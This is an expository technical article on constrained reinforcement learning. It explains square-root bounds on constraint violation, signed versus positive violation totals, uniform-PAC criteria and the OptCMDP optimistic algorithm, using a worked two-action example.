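# Square-root bounds on constraint violation in constrained reinforcement learning, and why total violation can still grow without limit

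## The constrained learning problem and two ways to add up violations

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping a measured cost under a limit. In driving, for example, the reward might be progress towards a destination and the cost might be crossings of the road's centre line. In medical treatment, the reward might be relief from a symptom and the cost might be a drug's side effects. The agent does not know at first how much each behaviour costs and can only learn this by acting, so some of what it tries may break the limit. Much of the theory allows for such violations and aims to bound them. The usual theorem bounds the violations, added up over $K$ attempts, by a constant times $\sqrt{K}$. How much safety this provides depends on what counts as a violation and how the violations are added up.

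### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has $S$ states, the situations the agent can be in, and $A$ actions. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. Every step yields a reward and a cost, each with a mean between 0 and 1. The agent has $K$ episodes. Each episode is one run of the task and lasts $H$ steps, after which the task restarts.

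A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for every state and every step, the probability of taking each action. Both the environment and the policy may involve chance, so an episode's total reward and total cost are random. Write $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_c(\pi)$ for their expected values. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \tau,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is the largest expected cost per episode that a policy may have. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular.

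Someone who knew all the transition probabilities, rewards and costs could use linear programming to compute the best policy that satisfies the constraint. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) reviews this method. The variables are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step, and expected reward and expected cost are both linear in them. In the learning problem studied in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), the agent knows the threshold but not the transitions, rewards or costs. Before episode $k$ it chooses a policy $\pi_k$ using the data from earlier episodes. It then runs the policy and records the states it visits and noisy readings of reward and cost. It has no simulator to practise on.

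### An example with two actions

The smallest possible CMDP has one state and one step per episode, a special case called a bandit problem. This hypothetical example has a threshold of 0.5 and two actions. "Wait" has reward 0 and cost 0. "Act" has reward 1, and its cost is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Every number computed for this example follows from these definitions by arithmetic.

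A policy here is a single number $p$, the probability of acting. Its expected reward is $p$ and its expected cost is $0.8p$. The constraint $0.8p \le 0.5$ means $p \le 0.625$, so the best safe policy acts with probability 0.625. Its expected reward is 0.625 per episode, and its expected cost equals the threshold.

Without a constraint, the agent would have no reason to randomise, because an average of two rewards never exceeds the larger one. The constraint rules out always acting, which has a cost of 0.8, and the only other pure choice, always waiting, earns nothing. Randomising between the two lets the agent act as often as the threshold allows.

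Larger problems behave the same way. Efroni and colleagues stress that the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to be random, and that the usual method of working backwards from the last step, picking the best action in each state, may fail. How much of the constraint budget the agent can use in one state depends on how much it uses in others. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) contains a two-state example in which the best policy changes with the distribution of starting states, whereas in an unconstrained problem one policy is optimal from every state. The randomness can be simple, though. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) quotes a result that, for a class of decision problems with $W$ constraints, it is enough to choose randomly among $W+1$ deterministic policies once at the start. With a single constraint, that means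 two policies, as in the earlier example.

All this assumes that the limit applies to the policy and not to each action. If every action had to have an expected cost below the threshold, the agent in the example could only ever wait. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) treat both versions in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, and they relax the stricter one because they consider it often too conservative.

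### Slack, and the right price for cost

A policy is strictly safe if its expected cost is below the threshold, and the difference is its slack, also called the "safety gap" or "Slater gap". Always waiting has slack 0.5, the most this example permits; acting with probability 0.25 has expected cost 0.2 and slack 0.3. If a policy's expected cost is slightly above the threshold, mixing in enough of a strictly safe policy brings it back to the threshold. The smaller the slack, the more of the safe policy the mixture needs. Many of the theorems assume that a strictly safe policy exists. The assumption that the agent knows one in advance is stronger.

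Instead of enforcing the limit directly, one can charge for cost. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a price per unit of cost, and with it the example becomes the problem of maximising

$$p - \lambda\,(0.8p - 0.5) = (1 - 0.8\lambda)\,p + 0.5\lambda .$$

The agent does best by always acting when $\lambda$ is below 1.25, because the factor in front of $p$ is positive, and by always waiting when $\lambda$ is above 1.25. At exactly 1.25 the factor is zero and every policy scores 0.625, which is the reward of the best safe policy. So 1.25 is the optimal multiplier, the only value of $\lambda$ at which acting with probability 0.625 is a best response. Every other policy is also a best response at that value, which is part of why algorithms that adjust $\lambda$ can swing between safe and unsafe policies.

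Two results that Efroni and colleagues take from convex optimisation give the same number. The first says that the optimal multiplier equals the rate at which the best achievable reward changes with the threshold. Here the best reward is $\tau/0.8 = 1.25\tau$ for thresholds up to 0.8, so raising the threshold by 0.01 adds 0.0125 to the best reward. The second says that the multiplier is at most the difference in reward between the best safe policy and a strictly safe one, divided by the strictly safe policy's slack. For "wait" this bound is $0.625/0.5 = 1.25$, which equals the multiplier in this example. In general the bound can exceed the multiplier, and it rises as the slack shrinks.

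### Reward regret and the two violation totals

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that satisfies the constraint. The reward regret after $K$ episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl( V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi_k) \bigr),$$

the expected reward lost by not having run $\pi^*$ from the beginning. It can be negative. An agent that always acts earns 0.375 more per episode than the best safe policy, because it ignores the limit.

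The violation of episode $k$ is $v_k = V_c(\pi_k) - \tau$, negative when the policy is safer than it had to be. There are two obvious ways to total these numbers:

$$\text{signed total} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k, \qquad \text{positive total} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{0, v_k\}.$$

Safe episodes offset unsafe ones in the signed total but count as zero in the positive total. Efroni and colleagues drew this distinction for CMDPs. In their notation, the agent minimises a cost $c$ and the constraint costs are $d_i$; when there are several constraints, they use the worst total. They pointed out that a bound on the positive total also bounds the signed total, but the converse fails because of what they call "error cancellations".

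The table works this out for five ways of spending 1,000 episodes in the example.

| Policies run | Reward regret | Signed total | Positive total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act with probability 0.625 every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act with probability 0.875 and 0.375 in turn | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Always act in 625 episodes, always wait in 375 | 0 | 0 | 187.5 |
| Always wait | 625 | −500 | 0 |
| Always act | −375 | 300 | 300 |

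The first three rows look perfect on reward regret and signed total, yet in the second row every other policy exceeds the threshold by 0.2. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, describe this alternation and object that driving too carefully in one episode does not make up for crashing in the one before. That is surely right for crashes. The objection is weaker when cost draws on a common pool, such as a yearly energy allowance, because using less in one episode offsets using more in a later one.

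Efroni and colleagues bounded the positive total for their two methods that plan with favourable estimates. For their two methods built on Lagrange multipliers, they could bound only the signed total, and they left open whether the positive total could be bounded too. Müller and colleagues were the first to bound it for an efficient primal-dual algorithm, one that updates the policy and the multiplier in turn.

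Papers use different names for the two totals. Müller and colleagues write of "weak" and "strong" regret. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) keeps "strong" but uses $T$ for the number of episodes. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) uses "violation" for the total with cancellation and "hard" violation for the one without. A plus sign in a formula does not show which total is meant. Liu and colleagues, for example, sum the signed violations before taking the positive part, so the third row of the table would still score zero. "Strong" regret usually applies the positive part to reward as well, which would give the alternating agent in the second row a reward regret of 125. Below, reward regret means the signed version unless stated otherwise.

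### A violation belongs to a policy

These totals are based on the expected cost of each episode's policy, not on the costs that occur in a particular run. The best safe policy in the example acts with probability 0.625 and then incurs a cost with probability 0.8, so half of its episodes end with a cost of 1, twice the threshold. Its violation is still zero in every episode, because its expected cost equals the threshold. An agent that always acts has a one-in-five chance of incurring no cost in an episode, but its violation in that episode is still 0.3. The agent therefore cannot determine its violation from a single episode and has to estimate it.

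In the example, the signed total is the expected number of costly episodes in excess of 500. The first three rows of the table all have an expected count of exactly 500, but in the second and third rows the positive total includes the excess cost from the many episodes that the agent began with a policy whose expected cost was too high.

Wachi and colleagues describe two kinds of constraint that apply to single runs. Chance constraints cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and almost-sure constraints require an episode's total cost to stay below the threshold with probability 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) includes a small problem that shows how much such constraints can differ from a limit on the average. Each move left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, and a move right stops both from accumulating. Under an almost-sure limit of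 5, the optimal policy goes left five times and stops. Under a limit of $c$ on expected damage, the optimal policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. For $c = 5$ that probability is 5/6, and about a third of episodes, $(5/6)^6$, end with damage above 5 (this last figure is calculated from the paper's formula).

An expected-cost constraint can still enforce a chance constraint if the cost is suitably chosen. Let the cost be 1 for every step in an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of ever entering such a state is at most the expected number of steps spent there. A threshold of 0.05 on the expected cost therefore guarantees a probability of at most 5 percent. Limiting the probability to 5 percent does not guarantee an expected cost of at most 0.05, because one episode can contain many unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement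 Learning* (2026) likewise finds that an expected-cost constraint can imply a chance constraint but that the two are not equivalent.

### Probability and order of growth

The theorems hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the user picks a small $\delta$ such as 0.05. This probability applies to the whole learning run, so with $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95 percent of runs satisfy the bound. The theorems guarantee nothing about the rest. Efroni and colleagues split $\delta$ equally among three possible failures: wrong confidence intervals for the costs, wrong intervals for the transitions, and fewer visits to some state and action than the policies should have produced. Liu and colleagues' guarantee of zero violation means that, with this probability, all $K$ policies in a run satisfy the constraint.

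Reducing $\delta$ widens the confidence radius only slightly, because $\delta$ enters through a logarithm. In the radius that Liu and colleagues use, the logarithmic term for the two-action example with $K = 1{,}000$ is about 13.4 at $\delta = 0.05$ and 15.7 at $\delta = 0.005$. The radius grows with the square root of that term, so cutting the risk of failure tenfold widens it by about 8 percent.

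A total is $O(\sqrt{K})$ if, for some constant $C$, it is at most $C\sqrt{K}$ for all large enough $K$. The constant can depend on anything except $K$, including $S$, $A$, $H$ and the slack. Quadrupling the number of episodes doubles this bound. A total is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $K$. Its average per episode then tends to zero, even if the total never stops growing.

The variant $\tilde{O}$ also drops logarithmic factors, which matter little next to $\sqrt{K}$ but do matter when a bound has no other source of growth. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* proves a bound of $\tilde{O}(1)$ on the positive total and lists $\log T$ among the quantities that the tilde hides, so the bound can still grow with the number of episodes. For bounded violation, Liu and colleagues require a single finite ceiling that holds for every $K$, but they apply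 it to a total in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

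## How a vanishing average goes with an unlimited total

Suppose a theorem bounds an agent's total violation over $K$ episodes by $C\sqrt{K}$. Dividing by $K$ gives a bound of $C/\sqrt{K}$ on the average. With $C = 1$, the two bounds are:

| Episodes $K$ | Bound on the total | Bound on the average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.001 |
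| 1 billion | 31,623 | 0.00003 |

A hundredfold increase in episodes multiplies the first bound by ten and divides the second by ten.

### Adding up ever smaller violations

In the two-action example, the best safe policy acts with probability 0.625, and always acting exceeds the threshold by 0.3. Take an agent that acts with probability $0.625 + 0.375/\sqrt{k}$ in episode $k$. It always acts in the first episode and then moves steadily towards the best safe policy. Its violation in episode $k$ is $0.3/\sqrt{k}$, which is down to 0.003 by episode 10,000. Comparing the sum with the area under the curve $1/\sqrt{x}$ gives

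$$2\sqrt{K+1} - 2 \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{K} - 1,$$

so the agent's total violation is about $0.6\sqrt{K}$. That is 60 after 10,000 episodes and 600 after a million, and it has no ceiling, although the agent's policy converges to the best safe one.

If the violation in episode $k$ has size $k^{-a}$, the total stays bounded only when $a$ exceeds 1. To see why, we can split the episodes into blocks that double in length (episode 1, episodes 2 and 3, episodes 4 to 7, and so on). The block that starts at episode $2^j$ has $2^j$ episodes with violations of roughly $2^{-ja}$ each, so it adds roughly $2^{j(1-a)}$ to the total. If $a$ is below 1, each block adds more than the one before. If $a = 1$, every block adds about the same amount, and the total after $K$ episodes grows like the logarithm of $K$. If $a$ exceeds 1, the additions shrink geometrically and sum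 to a finite number.

| Violation in episode $k$ | Total after 10,000 episodes | After 1 million | After 1 billion | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k^{-1/2}$ | 199 | 1,999 | 63,244 | none |
| $k^{-1}$ | 9.8 | 14.4 | 21.3 | none |
| $k^{-3/2}$ | 2.59 | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.612 |

### Why estimation errors add up to a square root

The exponent 1/2 comes from the error in estimating a mean from samples. The average of $n$ independent samples typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as much data. In the example, the cost of acting is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.4. The estimated cost is typically off by 0.04 after 100 tries and by 0.004 after 10,000.

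Suppose an agent treats its estimate $\hat{c}$ of this cost as exact and acts with probability $0.5/\hat{c}$, or always acts if that number exceeds 1. If $\hat{c}$ is too low by a small $e$, the agent exceeds the threshold by about $0.625e$. It acts in roughly 62.5 percent of episodes, so by episode $k$ its expected cost typically misses the threshold by $0.32/\sqrt{k}$. About half the time the estimate is too high and there is no violation. Under a normal approximation, the expected positive total is about $0.25\sqrt{K}$, which is 25 after 10,000 episodes and 250 after a million. The total grows without limit because the errors shrink too slowly for a finite sum, even though the agent always aims exactly at the threshold and has no bias towards risky actions.

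In a larger CMDP, the agent has a separate estimate for every state-action pair, and each estimate improves only when the agent visits that pair. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) adds up the resulting errors for each pair, then across pairs. Over $N$ visits to one pair, errors of $1/\sqrt{n}$ sum to at most $2\sqrt{N}$. The agent makes $KH$ visits across all $SA$ pairs, and the sum of the square roots is largest when these visits are spread evenly, which gives $\sqrt{SAKH}$. With 100 pairs, this is ten times the value for a single pair that receives all $KH$ visits. Errors in the estimated transitions need a separate argument. They increase the factor multiplying $\sqrt{K}$, but the final bound on the positive total is still of order $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithms.

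Some errors fade faster than sampling error. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) studies bandit problems in which the costs may depart from a fixed reference by a total of $C$ over the whole run. A running average over $t-1$ rounds dilutes this disturbance, so it contributes at most $C/(t-1)$ in round $t$ and at most $C(1+\ln T)$ in total over $T$ rounds. Sampling error still adds a term of order $\sqrt{T}$, which eventually dominates if $C$ stays fixed.

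An agent can avoid this growth in total violation even if its estimates improve no faster. If it aims below the threshold by more than its current estimation error, the positive part of its violation is zero. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* uses a safety margin that shrinks no faster than the errors do, which reduces reward.

### Permission to grow, proof of growth and observed growth

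An upper bound of $C\sqrt{K}$ allows total violation to grow but does not prove that it does. An agent that always waits has zero total violation and so satisfies every such bound. When a paper improves a bound from $K^{0.93}$ to $\sqrt{K}$, the proof may be tighter without any reduction in actual violation.

Showing that violations must grow requires a lower bound on the violations themselves. Müller and colleagues mention well-known lower bounds of order $\sqrt{K}$, but these concern lost reward in reinforcement learning without constraints. They do not force any violation, and they are compatible with Liu and colleagues' zero-violation algorithm. In many lower bounds, the hard problem also depends on $K$, with differences between actions that become harder to detect as $K$ increases. Such a bound does not show that the total grows like $\sqrt{K}$ on any single fixed problem.

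Experiments are even weaker evidence about an unlimited run. A total of 100 after 10,000 episodes fits both $\sqrt{K}$ and $10.9\ln K$, but after a billion episodes $\sqrt{K}$ would be 31,623 and $10.9\ln K$ about 225. Müller and colleagues ran the standard primal-dual algorithm on a randomly generated CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps, and averaged five runs. They concede that the curve of its positive total may look sublinear, but conclude that the total will grow linearly because the individual policies kept swinging across the threshold. That is a sensible reading of the plots, but it assumes that the swings continue after the experiment ends.

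### How many episodes can exceed the threshold?

A bound on the positive total also limits how often large violations happen. If $N$ episodes each violate by more than $\varepsilon$, together they contribute more than $\varepsilon N$. No other episode can reduce the positive total, so

$$N \le \frac{C\sqrt{K}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $C = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, at most 1,000 of the first 10,000 episodes can violate the constraint by more than 0.1, and at most 10,000 of the first million. The maximum number of such episodes rises tenfold, while their maximum share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent.

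Müller and colleagues make the same argument for any bound of order $K^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ below 1, but the exponent strongly affects how many episodes are needed before the bound is informative. Ignoring constants and logarithms, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) proves a bound of $\sqrt{K}$ for its algorithm, which guarantees that not all $K$ episodes have violations above 0.1 once $K$ passes 100. A bound of $K^{6/7}$ gives the same guarantee only after 10 million episodes, and the $K^{0.93}$ bound that Müller and colleagues proved gives it only after about 190 trillion.

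The signed total gives no such count. For the earlier agent that alternates between a risky and a cautious policy, the signed total never exceeds 0.2, however many violations occur. A small signed total does guarantee that if someone picks one of the $K$ past policies at random and runs it, the expected cost exceeds the threshold by at most the signed total divided by $K$. This guarantee is useful mainly after training in a simulator.

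Even the positive total does not distinguish a few large violations from many small ones. Compare the agent whose violation is $0.3/\sqrt{k}$ with one that runs the best safe policy except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it always acts. The second agent's positive total is about $0.3\sqrt{K}$, half that of the first. But the first agent violates by more than 0.1 only in the first eight episodes. The second violates by 0.3, the maximum for any policy in this example, 1,000 times in the first million episodes, and it continues to do so indefinitely.

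The second agent adapts a construction from *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017), which deals with lost reward in problems without constraints. The paper shows that for any regret bound that grows without limit, however slowly, some algorithm satisfies the bound and still makes infinitely many errors of a fixed size. In its medical example, an algorithm with the best possible regret bound could give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

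### Limiting large errors over an unlimited run

Dann and colleagues proposed a criterion that rules this out. Let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of episodes, over an unlimited run, in which the error exceeds $\varepsilon$. An algorithm is uniform-PAC (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$N_\varepsilon \le F(1/\varepsilon) \quad \text{for all } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ at once},$$

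where $F$ is a polynomial that may also depend on $S$, $A$, $H$ and $\log(1/\delta)$, but not on the number of episodes. Every error size then has a finite quota. The agent that always acts in episodes 1, 4, 9 and so on fails the test, because its quota for errors above 0.1 would have to be infinite.

A uniform-PAC guarantee covers every $\varepsilon$ at once, whereas an ordinary PAC guarantee fixes $\varepsilon$ in advance. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that exceeds the threshold by 0.005 in every episode makes no errors that count, but its positive total reaches 5 million after a billion episodes. Dann and colleagues point out that many PAC algorithms stop learning once their policy is good enough for the chosen $\varepsilon$. A uniform-PAC algorithm cannot stop at any fixed error, so its errors must converge to zero.

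*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) extends the uniform PAC criterion to CMDPs by separately counting the episodes in which lost reward exceeds $\varepsilon$ and those in which constraint violation does. Its algorithm limits both counts to order $\varepsilon^{-7}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the limit by about 128. The limit is finite but can be enormous, because it also includes a factor of $H^{25}$ and the seventh power of one over the slack.

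These quotas can be converted into a bound on the positive total. At most $K$ episodes can exceed any level, and at most $B\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$ can exceed level $\varepsilon$, where $B$ is a constant. Adding up the counts over all levels, with $u$ the largest possible violation, gives

$$\text{positive total} \le \int_0^u \min\{K,\, B\varepsilon^{-\alpha}\}\, d\varepsilon .$$

For $\alpha$ above 1, the integral grows like $K^{1-1/\alpha}$. An exponent of 2 gives $\sqrt{K}$, and Kitamura and colleagues' exponent of 7 gives $K^{6/7}$. The integral stays bounded as $K$ grows only if $\alpha$ is below 1. This is equivalent to the earlier condition $a > 1$, because violations of $k^{-a}$ exceed $\varepsilon$ about $\varepsilon^{-1/a}$ times, so $\alpha = 1/a$. Therefore, even when a uniform-PAC guarantee limits violations above every $\varepsilon > 0$ to finitely many episodes, the total violation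 can still grow without limit.

The guarantee also leaves out a fraction $\delta$ of runs, and those runs can make the expected regret linear. Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can keep the number of small errors finite with high probability on every two-armed bandit and also have sublinear expected regret on all of them. An agent that gives up on an action after finitely many tries may have been unlucky with it. If that action is the better one, the agent loses a fixed amount of reward in every later episode. The chance of this may be small, but it does not shrink as $K$ grows, so the expected loss grows linearly with $K$.

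### Guarantees for a known number of episodes

Many of these theorems assume that the user chooses the number of episodes, $K$, before learning starts. In their dual algorithm, Efroni and colleagues make the multiplier's step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Müller and colleagues set the step size, the regularisation strength and the largest allowed multiplier as powers of $K$. Kitamura and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing online CMDP algorithms were designed only for a fixed number of episodes.

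When an algorithm's settings depend on the planned number of episodes $K$, the bound $C\sqrt{K}$ applies to a different set-up for each $K$. A run planned for a million episodes is therefore not a continuation of one planned for 10,000, because its settings differ from the first episode. Efroni and colleagues' theorems also bound the total violation at every intermediate point $K' \le K$, but that bound is still of order $\sqrt{K}$. With a constant of 1 and a million planned episodes, it allows a total violation of 1,000 after the first 10,000 episodes, whereas a bound of $\sqrt{K'}$ would allow 100.

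One standard remedy, the doubling trick, restarts the algorithm with planned lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the total violation in each stretch of length $L$ is at most $C\sqrt{L}$, the total over $K$ episodes is at most about $3.4\,C\sqrt{K}$. The user must also divide $\delta$ among the restarts, which adds a logarithmic factor. The $\sqrt{K}$ bound then holds after every episode, but the algorithm is still not uniform-PAC. If it discards its data and begins each stretch with a large violation, large violations recur forever, about 30 times in the first billion episodes.

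Confidence intervals can also keep total violation growing. Optimistic algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty, often proportional to $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$, where $k$ is the current episode and $n$ is how often the agent has tried the action in that state. If the agent stops trying an action after 100 tries, this expression rises from 0.26 at episode 1,000 to 0.46 at episode one billion. Eventually the bonus is large enough to make the agent try the action again, and Dann and colleagues note that this happens infinitely often. In a CMDP, each of these new tries may violate a constraint.

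They replaced $\ln k$ with $\ln\ln n$, using the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from the true mean over an unlimited run. For an action with 100 tries, $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$ is 0.12 and stays there until the agent tries the action again. These figures omit constants and the term for $\delta$. Kitamura and colleagues adopted the same kind of bonus for CMDPs and combined it with step sizes that depend on the current episode rather than on a planned end.

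Changing only the step sizes is not enough to remove $K$ from an algorithm. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, the step size, regularisation and safety margin all depend on the current episode number, but the confidence bonus still contains the logarithm of $K$, the planned number of episodes.

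## Optimistic planning: violations caused by favourable cost estimates

An agent that plans with unadjusted cost estimates exceeds the threshold about half the time. OptCMDP, an optimistic algorithm from Efroni and colleagues, exceeds it far more often because it deliberately lowers its cost estimates before planning. Without this bias, a run of bad luck could make a good action look too costly, and the agent might stop trying it and never discover the mistake. The bias prevents this, but it also allows policies that exceed the threshold.

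### One episode of OptCMDP

OptCMDP adapts UCRL2, an earlier optimistic method for problems without constraints. Each episode goes through the same steps:

1. For every state, action and step of the episode, count the number of past visits, $n$. The counts are separate for each step because transition probabilities may differ from step to step.
2. Average the rewards, costs and next states observed on those visits.
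3. Put a confidence interval around each average. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the intervals contain the true values throughout the run.
4. Replace each cost by the lower end of its interval and each reward by the upper end.
5. Find the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is at most $\tau$. The transition probabilities may take any values inside their intervals.
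6. Run that policy for one episode and add the new data.

The interval around an average cost extends $\sqrt{L/n}$ to each side, where $L = 2\ln(6SAH(I+1)K/\delta)$ and $I$ is the number of constraints. For an average transition probability $\hat p$, the half-width is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)\,L_p}{n}} + \frac{14L_p}{3n}, \qquad L_p = \ln(6SAHK/\delta).$$

The first term is smaller for probabilities near 0 or 1. At $\hat p = 0.01$ it is a fifth of its size at $\hat p = 0.5$. For actions the agent has never tried, both formulas use $n = 1$.

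### Planning with occupancy measures

Step 5 extends the linear programme that solves a known CMDP. That programme's variables are the probabilities $q_h(s,a)$ of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$, which make up the policy's occupancy measure. The expected cost is linear in these variables, but it would be a sum of products if written in terms of the policy's action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a late state depends on every earlier choice.

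The entries of an occupancy measure must be non-negative and match the starting distribution, and the probability of being in a state at step $h$ must equal the probability of arriving there from step $h-1$. These conditions are linear too. Dividing $q_h(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ at step $h$ recovers the policy. In the two-action example, the only entries are $q(\text{act}) = p$ and $q(\text{wait}) = 1-p$. With known costs, the programme maximises $q(\text{act})$ subject to $0.8\,q(\text{act}) \le 0.5$ and returns $q(\text{act}) = 0.625$.

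OptCMDP has to choose transition probabilities as well, and multiplying these by $q$ would make the problem non-linear. Efroni and colleagues therefore use larger variables $z_h(s,a,s')$, the probability of being in $s$, taking $a$ and moving to $s'$. If $w$ is the half-width of the interval around $\hat p$, the transition probability stays inside the interval when

$$(\hat p - w)\sum_y z_h(s,a,y) \;\le\; z_h(s,a,s') \;\le\; (\hat p + w)\sum_y z_h(s,a,y),$$

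which is linear in $z$. This freedom is a second source of underestimated cost. Suppose an action leads to a state of cost 1 with true probability 0.3, and the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.4. The programme may plan as if the probability were 0.2.

### Why unsafe policies pass the test

When all the intervals contain the true values, every policy that satisfies the real constraint also satisfies the estimated one. The linear programme can evaluate such a policy with the true transitions, since they lie inside their intervals, and it uses costs no higher than the true ones. The policy's estimated cost is therefore at most its true cost, which is at most $\tau$. So the programme has a solution whenever a safe policy exists, and the best safe policy is always among the candidates.

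Underestimating the cost can lead to a violation. If the interval for the cost of acting runs from 0.7 to 0.9, OptCMDP uses 0.7 and accepts any probability of acting up to $0.5/0.7 = 0.714$. It then picks 0.714, which has the most reward but a true expected cost of 0.571, above the limit of 0.5. Most of the accepted probabilities are safe, but maximising reward selects the least safe one. In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) identify this as the flaw in ordinary optimism, since a policy can meet the constraint in the optimistic model and break it in the real one.

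*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* uses the same construction when losses may change arbitrarily between episodes. It relies on two properties: the optimistic set always contains the safe set, and it shrinks towards the safe set as data accumulate. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the first property to get an upper bound on the best available slack, since optimistic estimates can only make that slack look larger.

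### From interval widths to the theorem

Let $\tilde V_k(\pi_k)$ be the expected cost of episode $k$'s policy under the lowered costs and the transitions that the programme chose. The violation splits into two parts:

$$V_c(\pi_k) - \tau = \bigl[V_c(\pi_k) - \tilde V_k(\pi_k)\bigr] + \bigl[\tilde V_k(\pi_k) - \tau\bigr].$$

The second bracket is never positive, because the programme enforces the estimated constraint. A policy can therefore exceed the threshold by no more than OptCMDP underestimated its cost.

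That amount breaks down step by step. Each step contributes the error in its own cost, plus the errors in its transition probabilities multiplied by the cost still to come, which is at most of order $H$. Up to a constant factor and logarithms, this gives

$$\text{positive total} \;\lesssim\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Bigl(w^{c} + H\sum_{s'} w^{p}(s')\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $w^c$ and $w^p(s')$ are the half-widths for the cost and the transitions at the state and action of step $h$. The expectation follows the policy that the agent actually runs in the real environment. An error therefore counts only as often as the agent visits the state and action in question, and each visit narrows the intervals there.

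One step of the published proof needs a small correction. Efroni and colleagues treat the first bracket as never negative, but their lemma only shows that some transition model in the intervals underestimates the cost. The programme chooses its model partly for its reward, so that model could overestimate the cost. The bound still holds, because the positive part of the violation is at most the absolute value of the first bracket, and their lemma on estimation errors applies to absolute values.

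To add up the widths, note that the $KH$ visits spread over $HSA$ separate counts, which gives $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$ for the costs. The transitions add a factor of $H$ for later costs and a factor of $\sqrt{\mathcal N}$, where $\mathcal N$ is the largest number of next states that any state and action can lead to with non-zero probability. The theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the positive total at every point up to episode $K$ is at most

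$$\tilde O\Bigl(\sqrt{S\mathcal N H^4K} + (\sqrt{\mathcal N}+H)H^2SA\Bigr).$$

The same bound holds for lost reward when safe and unsafe episodes cannot offset each other.

The published $\sqrt K$ term seems to be missing a factor of $A$ under the root. Multiplying out the terms in the proof gives $\sqrt{SA\mathcal N H^4K}$, and the constant term in the same line still contains $A$. Later papers restate the bound differently. Bura and colleagues write $S\sqrt{AH^4K}$, which follows from the proof when $\mathcal N$ is replaced by its maximum, $S$. Liu and colleagues write $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, because they bound $\mathcal N$ by $S^2A$, as if it counted transitions over all states and actions together. With 100 states, their version is ten times as large. The proof uses the count for only one state-action pair at a time, so the smaller version looks right.

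The theorem assumes only that some policy satisfies the constraint. It does not require a strictly safe policy, and the bound does not grow as the slack shrinks. If the threshold in the example were 0, the only safe policy would be to always wait, which would have no slack, but the theorem would still apply.

### The total in the two-action example

Suppose the agent knows both rewards and knows that waiting is free, so that it has to learn only the cost of acting. After acting $n$ times, it has an average cost $\hat c$ and plans with $\hat c - \beta/\sqrt n$, where $\beta = \sqrt L$. It acts with probability

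$$p = \frac{0.5}{\hat c - \beta/\sqrt n},$$

or always, if this number exceeds 1 or the lowered cost is not positive. When $p$ is below 1, the estimated cost of the policy is exactly 0.5, so the violation is

$$0.8p - 0.5 = p\,\bigl(0.8 - \hat c + \beta/\sqrt n\bigr).$$

As long as the interval contains 0.8, the bracket lies between 0 and $2\beta/\sqrt n$. No episode has a negative violation, so the signed and positive totals are equal.

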